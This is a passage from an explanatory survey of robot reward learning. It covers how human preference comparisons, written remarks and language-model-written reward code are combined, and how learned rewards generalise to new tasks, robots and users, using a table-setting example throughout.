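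| HuGE | 4-piece castle (3 kitchen subtasks with non-experts) | Program for the castle, 109 non-experts for the kitchen | Dense and staged, but untuned |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 4 kinds of item on a table | Probably the researchers | Success or failure, in simulation only |

HuGE comes closest to comparing non-expert preferences with hand-written rewards, but it used its volunteers' answers to guide exploration, not as the reward. Freeform Preference Learning has the most realistic tasks but the weakest hand-written rewards. A dense reward for the real table would need the position of every plate and cup at each step, which the robot's cameras don't supply directly.

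In simulation those positions are available, and researchers have compared hand-written rewards with another kind of learned reward. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* derives a reward from expert videos by dividing the task into stages and measuring progress within each. The learned reward was tested on 14 manipulation tasks, some in a simulated kitchen, and matched or beat handcrafted dense rewards on several of the hard ones. HuGE's volunteers, by contrast, were not experts and needed only a short explanation and two minutes.

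## Combining written rewards with human preferences

Engineers can usually write a rough reward even when they can't write a perfect one. In the table task, a single line of code can reward the robot for moving its gripper towards the next item, which gives it something to learn from before anyone has compared any clips. Several methods start with a rough reward, written by an engineer or a language model, and use people's judgements to improve it.

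### A rough reward plus a learned correction

The method in *Residual Reward Models* adds a correction to the written reward:

reward = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r₀ is the written reward, and r′ is a neural network that learns from comparisons. The program uses the sum of r₀ and r′ to predict people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, but training changes only r′.

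Suppose r₀ gives 0.3 points for moving straight towards the plate and 0.1 for going around a glass in the way. If people prefer the detour, a correction of −0.2 for the straight move and +0.2 for the detour reverses the order. Each correction lies between −1 and 1, so corrections can change the gap between two steps by at most 2 points. The program scales down written rewards that vary too widely for the corrections to reverse their order.

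The researchers added the correction to PEBBLE and tested it on robot arm and walking tasks, with a program supplying the labels. For the arm, the hand-written reward was the negative sum of the distances from the gripper to the object and from the object to the goal. They also tried rewards written by GPT-5 and rewards learned from demonstrations. All three kinds did better than PEBBLE alone.

The arm tasks normally used 5,000 or more labels. When the researchers asked 5 questions at a time instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%. When training started with a reward written by an engineer or GPT-5, the success rate stayed at 85% or higher. The written reward also made wrong answers less harmful. On a button-pressing task where 10% of answers were wrong, the robot succeeded 99% of the time with the hand-written reward and 16% without it. When 15% of answers were wrong, it succeeded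 46% of the time with the hand-written reward and 2% without it.

The written reward doesn't have to be good. In one test, robots trained on written rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, but adding the correction raised this to 100%. When the researchers reversed the sign of the written reward, so that it penalised progress, the robot still learned to press the button. This is possible because r′ takes r₀ as an input and can learn that people prefer clips in which r₀ is low. On a door-unlocking task, however, the reversed reward made learning slower than PEBBLE with no written reward.

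The largest gain came on a task where a physical arm picked up a cube and carried it to a target. After 800,000 steps of training in simulation, the arm succeeded 95% of the time with the correction method and never with PEBBLE. But the written reward was the distance from the gripper to the cube, and the reward that generated the labels included a term based on the same distance, so the engineer had already supplied part of the reward that the method was supposed to learn from the labels.

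In one test, five volunteers gave 400 answers in total for a window-opening task. The robot again learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE. None of these tasks has as many ordered subtasks as setting a table.

### When the written reward rewards standing still

A plausible written reward can also hinder training. For a simulated two-legged robot, the researchers gave GPT-5 a short task description and the simulator's source code, but not the benchmark's reward. GPT-5 wrote a reward with up to 1 point for walking at 1 m/s, 0.5 for keeping the torso upright and 0.5 for keeping it at the right height.

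The speed term is a bell curve centred on 1 m/s, so unlike the benchmark, it also penalises walking faster than that. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an upright robot gets at different speeds, calculated from the two formulas.

| Speed | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 50% | 17% |
| 0.25 m/s | 51% | 38% |
| 0.5 m/s | 57% | 58% |
| 1 m/s | 100% | 100% |
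| 1.5 m/s | 57% | 100% |
| 2 m/s | 50% | 100% |

Standing still earns half of GPT-5's reward, and a robot taking its first slow steps gains almost nothing more. The correction had to offset this before the robot could learn to walk. The robot learned more slowly than with a hand-written reward that only penalised leaning over, although GPT-5's rewards had been the best of the three kinds on the arm tasks. The researchers deliberately used GPT-5's code without revising it. A few rounds of training and rewriting might have exposed the problem.

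### Eureka automates the trial and error

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 do this rewriting. They gave it a task description and the simulator's source code, and it wrote 16 reward functions. A program trained an agent on each one and scored the agents with a task measure. GPT-4 then received the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, producing 400 candidate rewards.

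The record of each term matters because a single score doesn't show why a reward failed. If a penalty stays the same throughout training, for example, the agent probably isn't learning from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. That figure appears to include ties, since they also say Eureka matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the learning algorithm's settings were tuned to their rewards. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and choose between them using the same measure that was used to compare it with the experts.

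Eureka needs no human preferences, but someone has to write the measure of task success. This is easy for setting a table, where a program can count the items in place, but much harder for a jump that should look human.

### Choosing between trained agents

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the task measure with a person's choices. A language model writes six reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and a person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The model receives both choices, with a training record similar to Eureka's, and writes six new reward functions.

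Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing one of the five winners takes another four, for 49 in total.

In the main experiment, a program made these choices using each task's own score. Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with PEBBLE and two other standard methods on nine simulated tasks. On the seven harder tasks, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat all three methods with 15,000 comparisons. The table shows scores on four of these tasks.

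| Method | Four-legged "ant" | Humanoid | Opening a cabinet | Five-finger hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | 8.54 | 6.16 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4's rewards, no feedback | 9.35 | 8.31 | 1.00 | 9.48 |
| ICPL, 49 comparisons | 12.04 | 9.23 | 1.00 | 13.23 |
| Eureka, with the task's own score | 10.86 | 9.06 | 1.00 | 11.53 |

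The most important result is in the third row, where the best of 30 rewards that GPT-4 wrote without feedback also beat the standard methods given 15,000 comparisons on all seven tasks. Most of ICPL's advantage therefore comes from what GPT-4 could work out from the task description and source code alone. The preferences added a smaller improvement, which brought ICPL to about Eureka's level.

Comparison counts also leave out how much training each method needs. Each of ICPL's comparisons is between two fully trained agents, and a search takes 30 training runs. The scores in the table are the best from five searches, or 150 runs, while each standard method seems to have had only five runs. Yu and colleagues report that ICPL's average across all rounds is still higher than the standard methods' scores. On the robot hand, the gap is too large to be explained by picking the best scores.

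### How much real people added to ICPL

Yu and colleagues also recruited seven volunteers with no experience of the tasks. Five of them gave feedback on five of the benchmark tasks. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was obeying.

When real people made the choices, scores were 18.4% higher on average than with no feedback, compared with 27.4% when a program made them. But the 18.4% average depends heavily on one task, a flying robot whose score improved by 55%, from −0.041 to −0.018. The standard deviations on that task were about 0.3, so the change could easily be due to chance. Without that task, the average improvement from people's choices is 8.7%.

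The other two volunteers tried to make a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no written score. With many of the language model's rewards, the robot raised one leg and pushed off with the other. A program that only checked whether the robot had left the ground would probably have accepted this. In the trial that the 2024 version of *ICPL* describes, a volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but failed to leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

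Twenty other volunteers compared this jump with the best one from rewards written without feedback, and 17 preferred this jump. The other jump was a strong baseline because another volunteer had picked it from five searches with 36 rewards each. However, the vote compared only two videos, and neither came from a reward that an engineer had written for the task.

Volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds while new agents trained. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, CARD, that revises reward code without training an agent at every round, which could shorten the wait.

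### Turning a remark into a reward

Picking the best video doesn't let a person explain what should change. In *ROSETTA* (2026), Srivastava, Wang and colleagues let people write a remark instead. A person watches a video of a robot and comments in ordinary language, and language models turn the comment into code in three steps:

1. **Grounding** works out what the remark refers to. In one example, a person first asked for the robot to start further back, and then wrote "no, get it to the center". The grounded version asks the robot to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back.
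2. **Staging** splits the new goal into stages, each with its own reward.
3. **Coding** writes the reward function, following a checklist of common reward-design problems.

The coding step produced several versions, and the researchers trained agents on up to three of them. The person chose the best video and could then write another remark. When remarks depended on context, people were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 85% of them with grounding, compared with 70% without it.

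Five people hired through a freelancing website wrote the remarks. The short tasks involved pushing a ball or putting it in a bin, and the long ones involved stacking cubes, sorting objects into bins, or putting objects in a drawer.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks | 80 | 36 |
| Average success rate | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Annotator more satisfied than with the previous video | 84.8% | 88.8% |
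| Satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | 76.4 | 92.4 |

A high success rate can be misleading, because the generated code also defines success. If an oddly worded remark barely changes the reward the language model writes, the robot can succeed every time at the wrong task. The researchers found several such cases. Annotators chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. One annotator, who had asked the robot to push a ball next to a bin, preferred a policy that pushed it gently but failed over policies that picked the ball up and put it there.

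Srivastava and colleagues also compared ROSETTA with Eureka and *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which writes dense reward code from a description of the goal. ROSETTA did much better than both when a remark changed the task, but about as well when a remark only corrected the robot's performance. Each method had one round to respond, which suits ROSETTA because the other two normally refine a reward for a fixed goal over several rounds. Srivastava and colleagues did not compare ROSETTA with rewards that an engineer had written for the same remarks.

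### How ROSETTA shortens long tasks

On the long tasks, the robot chose among three ready-made skills (pick, place and push), each typically lasting up to 100 motor commands. It also received the positions of the objects and the current stage of the task.

The discount factor on these tasks was 0.2, so a reward three skills later counted for 0.8% of its value. The robot therefore learned each stage mainly from that stage's own reward. This works well if the language model splits the task correctly. The 82.2% success rate is evidence that the model usually can, but it doesn't show that these rewards would solve credit assignment over a thousand motor commands.

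The researchers also banned requests that referred to history, such as asking the gripper to pause 2 cm above a ball and then continue down. The reward code receives only the current situation and, when the robot uses skills, the one before it, so it can't check whether the robot has already paused. The most successful agents paused above the ball and stayed there. For the same reason, nobody could ask a table-setting robot not to pick up a fork it had already put down. An engineer could remove this restriction by adding a variable that records the earlier event.

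Errors in the reward code can also persist from one remark to the next. In one long task, a reward set the target for picking up an apple 0.1 metres above the apple. The robot still learned the task because the success check was correct and it had some luck. After the next remark, the language model copied the mistake into the new reward. The robot then repeatedly reached for the apple without lowering its gripper far enough, and both its success rate and the annotator's satisfaction score were zero. The annotator could see that the gripper was too high but couldn't have found the cause without reading the code.

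### What people do and what engineers provide

| Method | What a non-expert does | What an engineer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Residual reward | Picks the better of two clips, hundreds of times | A rough reward and the measurements it needs |
| Eureka | Nothing | A simulator, its source code and a task measure |
| ICPL | Picks the best and worst of six videos, five times | A simulator and its source code |
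| ROSETTA | Writes a remark and picks from a few videos | A simulator, its source code, a coding checklist, and skills for long tasks |

None of these methods lets a non-expert train a robot without help. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, points out that writing rewards as code moves much of the difficulty to dividing up the task, choosing features and getting reliable measurements. If no variable records how hard the robot grips a glass, a language model can't write a penalty for gripping it too hard. On physical robots, the residual method measured position using a marker attached to the cube, and Srivastava and colleagues used software that located the cubes in a camera image.

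A learned correction can make up for some variables missing from the written reward. In two tests with camera images, the written reward couldn't use the object's current position, and agents trained on it alone almost never succeeded. Adding the correction solved both tasks, but took 5,000 labels for one and 10,000 for the other. *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay et al., 2026) describes another way to avoid writing reward code. Its method uses a language model to turn people's written remarks into labels for individual situations, then trains a reward model on those labels.

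Eureka is the obvious first choice for tasks that run in a simulator and have a reliable measure of success, because it uses no human time during the search. ICPL suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can measure it, and ROSETTA suits a user whose wishes keep changing. All three train many agents, which is rarely practical on a physical robot. The residual method needs only one training run and can use any available rough reward, including one from a language model. Before using such a reward, an engineer should calculate how much of it the robot could collect by standing still.

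## Applying a learned reward to unseen tasks, people and preferences

Collecting comparisons takes time, so it would help if a reward model trained for one purpose also worked for others. Researchers use the word "generalisation" for at least four kinds of reuse. For a model trained to judge table setting, they are:

- The same robot starts doing something that no clip showed, such as sweeping the glass into place with its arm.
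- The task changes, for example from setting the table to clearing it.
- A different person uses the robot and cares more about careful handling than about speed.
- Someone wants a quality that nobody considered in the comparisons, such as quiet.

### New behaviour: small errors and large losses

A reward model can be almost perfect on its test data and still train a bad policy. Suppose the recorded attempts at setting the table are of three kinds:

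| Attempt | Share of recordings | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| Clumsy | 39.9% | 6 | 6 |
| Sweeps the glass into place and knocks off the plate | 0.1% | 0 | 12 |

The average error is 0.1% of 12 points, or 0.012 points per attempt. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a sweeping attempt, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a policy trained to maximise the predicted return sweeps every time and earns 0 points instead of 10. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy, and researchers call a small average error combined with a large regret an error–regret mismatch.

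More recordings of the same kind barely help, because sweeping stays rare in them. Labelling the new policy's own attempts, where the error is 12 points every time, helps more. An engineer can also limit how far the policy strays from the recordings. If no kind of attempt may become more than ten times as common as before, the robot can sweep in at most 1% of attempts and loses only 0.1 points on average. This limit would also hold back a rare behaviour that was better.

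McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that most earlier studies tested only agents trained alongside their reward models. The team instead used finished reward models to train new policies from scratch, and found failures in small tabular worlds and continuous control tasks. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models had earlier failed in the same way on some Atari games.

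Accuracy on held-out data is still useful. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score videos of robots and used the scores as rewards on three simulated manipulation tasks. More accurate models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. However, these policies had already learned from demonstrations, so they probably strayed less from familiar behaviour than a policy trained from scratch would.

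### Coincidental features and stated reasons

Some errors come from coincidences in the comparisons. If every neat table in the clips happens to have white plates, the model can predict people's answers from the color of the plates. It will then give a messy table with white plates a higher reward than a neat one with blue plates.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this with a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours.

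Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips. The program then splits each clip's score into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder. Suppose the scores early in training are:

| Clip | Part related to the reason | Remainder | Total |
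|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the large red cube | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Picks the small blue cube | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total scores already predict the person's choice with 95% confidence, so the usual method would change them little. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley–Terry formula only to the part of each score related to the reason. Those parts are tied here, so the formula gives a probability of 50%. ReCouPLe also penalises the squared difference between the remainders, which is (4 − 1)² = 9. Training therefore has to move the difference in score into the part related to the reason.

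This doesn't guarantee that the part related to the reason measures size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along the direction for "larger" and still fit all the answers. But Hwang and colleagues trained on several tasks at once, including some where the larger cube was blue. The same reason applied to both colours, so redness couldn't explain every answer. The table shows how often each method ranked pairs correctly on the picking task after the colours were swapped.

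| Training | Simulator data, 2 tasks | Simulator data, 4 tasks | Camera images, 2 tasks | Camera images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from several tasks | 60% | 71% | 17% | 53% |
| Reasons added as an extra label | 62% | 70% | 29% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe | 82% | 77% | 71% | 96% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 17% is mostly following the colour. With images, adding tasks helped every method, and ReCouPLe helped further. With simulator data, giving reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons was enough for 78% accuracy on picking.

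Programs supplied all the comparisons and reasons, and every reason was true. People give incomplete reasons, and penalizing whatever a reason leaves out can then do harm. Someone who prefers a clip because it is both quick and gentle, but mentions only that it is quick, would train this version of the model to ignore gentleness. Hwang and colleagues also tested a looser version, which requires only that the stated reason matter more than everything else. It suits comparisons between clips that differ in many ways. Unlike Peng and colleagues' mushroom method, neither version needs a list of features.

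### New tasks with a few new answers

Training on reasons as well as comparisons can also help a model judge a task for which it has no comparisons. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it past a wall. They then tested it on picking and placing without a wall, for which it had no comparisons. It ranked 66% of pairs correctly, which is better than the 55% for a model trained without reasons but still far from reliable.

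A few answers about the new task make the problem easier. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained a reward model on old tasks so that it could adapt quickly to new ones. If ψ stands for the network's weights, one adjustment to the answers from task i is

ψᵢ′ = ψ − α × (gradient of the loss on task i)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Hejna and Sadigh's method uses an algorithm called MAML to find weights ψ that give a low loss on the old tasks after the adjustment, whereas ordinary training would look for weights that already give a low loss on all of them. The weights ψ may work poorly on every task at first, but a few answers are enough to improve them. Whenever new answers arrive, the program returns to the original ψ and adapts it again using all the answers so far.

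The researchers trained the model on ten Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. The robot solved almost all of the new tasks nearly every time, with a twentieth as many labels as PEBBLE. For example, a task that took PEBBLE 25,000 labels would need 1,250.

This count leaves out the labels for the old tasks. Each old task had 25 variations, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million comparisons in total. A program labelled them using known rewards. People would need 1,500 hours to do the same at the rate Christiano and colleagues estimated, 1,000 answers an hour. The method saves human labelling overall only if the old tasks already have written rewards or if many new tasks use the same old-task labels.

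Four people familiar with robot learning or reinforcement learning also trained policies. On a simple reaching task, each gave 48 answers per policy, and the adapted model did better than PEBBLE for all four. Results got worse when a person agreed with the benchmark's reward less than about 75% of the time.

Pretraining on old tasks can also make a reward model less useful on a new one. In a door-closing task, a robot trained with PEBBLE made progress by slamming its arm into the door. The pretrained reward model gave more reward for grasping the handle first, which is harder to learn. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the owner minds the door being slammed, but no one had asked the robot to use the handle in this task. Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better on a task very unlike the old ones.

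### New tasks with no new answers

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused human comparisons from old tasks to train a robot on a new task, without collecting any more. They had gathered 100 comparisons for each of a few old tasks from students and staff with some experience of robot manipulation. While the robot practises the new task, the program labels pairs of its clips by finding similar pairs from the old tasks and copying their answers.

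The program compares pairs of clips by how the two clips in each pair differ. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts one list from the other. A second network compresses this difference into a form that should be similar across tasks. For example, a pair in which one arm approaches a drawer directly and the other wanders could match a pair that shows the same difference with a window.

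Suppose half of a new pair's match is with an old pair where people chose the first clip, 30% is with another such pair, and 20% is with a pair where people chose the second. The program labels the first clip as better, with a confidence of 0.8. It then multiplies this by a measure of how familiar the pair looks:

weight = 0.8 × exp(−error / average error on old pairs)

The error is how much information is lost when the second network compresses and reconstructs the pair. If the error is twice the average, the weight is 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.11, so the label has little influence on the reward model.

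In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat agents trained on the new task's own reward, although the results appear only as learning curves. Most of the old tasks closely resembled the new one, such as lifting a cube and placing an object before stacking cubes. When the old tasks came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, the policies from simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and placed an object in a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier method that matched the raw clips.

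Wang and colleagues then examined what their model had transferred from the old tasks. The clips it rated as better tended to show more progress towards the object and a more direct path. They also tended to show smoother movement, though this link was weaker. Almost any manipulation task benefits from these qualities, which helps explain why the answers transferred. The researchers say that tasks where preferences depend on qualities missing from all the old tasks are still an open problem.

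### Reward models trained on many robots

A larger version of this idea trains one reward model on videos from many robots and tasks. The user types an instruction, and the model scores how well a video follows it.

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on 45,072 examples scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public robot videos show successes, so they created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Adding these failures reduced the average error of the smaller of their two models from 1.45 points to 0.85 on the test videos. The larger model's error was 0.67 points. The test instructions did not appear in the training data, but the test videos came from the same collections as the training videos.

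Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robots to train a model both to estimate progress at each moment and to pick the better of two attempts. They tested it on new scenes from three institutions, where its ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. This score has the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, so if there are no ties, 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%. Without training on comparisons, a version that learned only to estimate progress scored 0.31.

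Both groups used their models to improve policies on real robots. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts per task.

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward | With another reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | 75% (person judged success) |
| Opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% (person judged success) |
| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% (Robometer) |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% (Robometer) |

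The two-stage task is the most relevant to long horizons. A separate model split the instruction into stages, and Robometer determined when the robot could move on to the next stage. RoboReward often gave high scores for the wrong object, so the robot moved on too early. But two stages is still short, and Robometer processes only eight frames of an attempt at a time. Liang and colleagues note that this limits its memory of important events in very long tasks.

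General-purpose models can now score a robot's progress without any robot training, if the prompt is well designed. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that such models tend to assume the robot succeeded. When the researchers gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score progress at "unfolding the shirt", it wrote code that rewarded any change between frames.

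Their method therefore uses two model calls. The first receives the video and a list of objects in the scene, but not the instruction, and describes the video. The second reads the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against those criteria. With GPT-6 Astra, the method beat all the other reward models on three benchmarks, including the RoboReward and Robometer test sets. A better general-purpose model can therefore improve the reward without more robot data.

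### Progress or a person's wishes?

All three models mainly score whether the robot is completing the task, not whether it does so the way a particular person likes. Under RoboReward's scoring guide, an attempt earns a 5 if the final state satisfies every requirement. A robot that sets the table correctly would therefore earn a 5 even if it banged down each plate.

Robometer's comparisons don't record personal taste either, because a program made them. It ranked successes above failures, attempts that matched the instruction above those that didn't, and forward videos above partly reversed ones. For a successful attempt, the progress target rises steadily from 0 to 1 however long the attempt takes. The researchers reduced both videos in each comparison to eight frames so that the model couldn't use length as a sign of quality. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it removes much of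 the information someone who cares about speed would want the model to use.

A user could type "set the table gently", but this would work only if gentleness is visible in the frames and the model checks for it. In D&A, the success criterion describes the state of the world once the task is complete, so it is poorly suited to preferences about how the robot does the task. A demonstration can convey more. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* notes that models that take a whole demonstration as the goal receive the intended procedure as well as the final state.

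These models could still save people a lot of work. For example, the residual method could use a progress score as its rough reward, so people would only need to make comparisons to teach the robot how they want the task done.

### New people

If people differ in known ways, a program can learn from many people's answers what kinds of users exist, then ask a new user a few questions to work out which kind they are. This way, it doesn't have to learn each person's reward from scratch.

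Suppose half of all users are hurried and half are careful. A hurried user's total reward for a fast, rough clip is 2 points higher than for a slow, gentle one, and a careful user's is 2 points lower. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a careful user chooses the gentle clip 88% of the time and a hurried user 12% of the time. If a new user chooses the gentle clip, the probability that they are careful rises from 50% to 88%. It is 98% after two such choices and 99.8% after three.

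With only two types, the program would be wrong about someone who values speed and care equally. It can avoid this by giving each user a separate weight for each quality. It could then serve a user whose mix of the two matches nobody in the data. Similarly, the robot in Freeform Preference Learning combined a peg and a speed that had never occurred together.

The two studies of new tasks did not test whether a reward learned from one person suited another. Hejna and Sadigh's four users were all trying to convey the same benchmark goal, and Wang and colleagues scored their robots by task success or the benchmark's reward.

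*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a person's wish stays the same but the objects change. If someone demonstrates packing a paintbrush because they want art supplies in the bag, the learned reward may apply only to paintbrushes. GIFT shows a language model what the person did and what an ordinary controller would have done, and asks it what intention explains the difference. When new objects appear, the language model decides which ones serve that intention. The robot then treats modelling clay as if it were a paintbrush and ignores a toothbrush, without any change to the reward itself.

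In simulated tests with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted which of two attempts a person would prefer more accurately than methods that matched objects by appearance or name. It beat the best alternative by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. It could also learn different intentions for the same task, such as packing art supplies or reading material, but each intention needed its own demonstrations, so the tests did not cover new qualities or new mixtures of qualities.

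Treating two objects as the same can also lose information. If GIFT treated a crystal glass like the plastic cup in the demonstrations, the robot would put the glass in the right place but might handle it no more carefully than the cup. The language model may also infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and Amin and colleagues note that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when its inference is uncertain.

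### A user who wants quiet

Now suppose that people compared table-setting clips only for speed and care, and the reward model uses just those two qualities. A new user has a sleeping baby and wants the robot to be quiet. They compare three attempts, with each quality scored out of 10:

| Attempt | Speed | Care | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The user prefers B to C and C to A, but no weights for speed and care can reproduce this order. A and B have the same speed and the same care, so they receive the same score, and C can't rank between them. C is quieter than A but slower and noisier than B, and a large weight on care would put it first. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network wouldn't help, because its inputs for A and B would still be identical.

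The program may also misrepresent what the user wants. Choosing B over C suggests a preference for speed, and choosing C over A suggests a preference for care. If the model gives the first answer a probability of p, it must give the second 1 − p. Their joint probability, p(1 − p), is highest when p is 50%. The best-fitting weights therefore rate B and C as equally good and treat the user's answers as guesses, even when the user has a clear preference.

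The fix depends on why noise is missing. If the robot has a microphone and the model receives the sound, new comparisons may be enough, provided people can hear the clips and some clips differ in noise without differing much in speed. If every recorded attempt is loud, the robot first has to produce quieter ones. If the model receives only silent video, it needs a new input, or at least a visible clue such as how fast each plate is moving when it touches the table. ROSETTA writes a new reward for each remark, so it isn't limited to the old list of qualities, but it still needs a variable that measures noise.

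### When to ask new questions

The simplest sign that a reward model may lack a quality a user cares about is a remark, such as "it's too loud", that matches nothing in the model.

A run of surprising answers can also be a sign that the model is missing a quality the user cares about. If the model is 95% sure of each of 20 answers, the user should contradict it about once. Five or more contradictions would occur by chance in only about one such set in 400. The user may simply weigh speed and care differently from other people, so the program should first re-estimate the weights. If the contradictions continue, or the re-estimated model can explain the answers only as guesses, a quality is probably missing.

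To check whether a user notices something the model misses, the program can choose eight pairs that the model scores as ties and show each pair twice, some time apart and with the clips' positions swapped. Someone who was guessing would have a 1 in 256 chance of choosing the same clip both times in all eight pairs. A user who does this can see or hear a difference that the model doesn't take into account. The program should then ask what the difference is and show new comparisons about it.

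The usual measures of uncertainty can miss this problem. The quiet user may be watching ordinary clips, which PrefO2O's reconstruction error wouldn't flag. An ensemble of reward models that learned only about speed and care can also agree about all of them.
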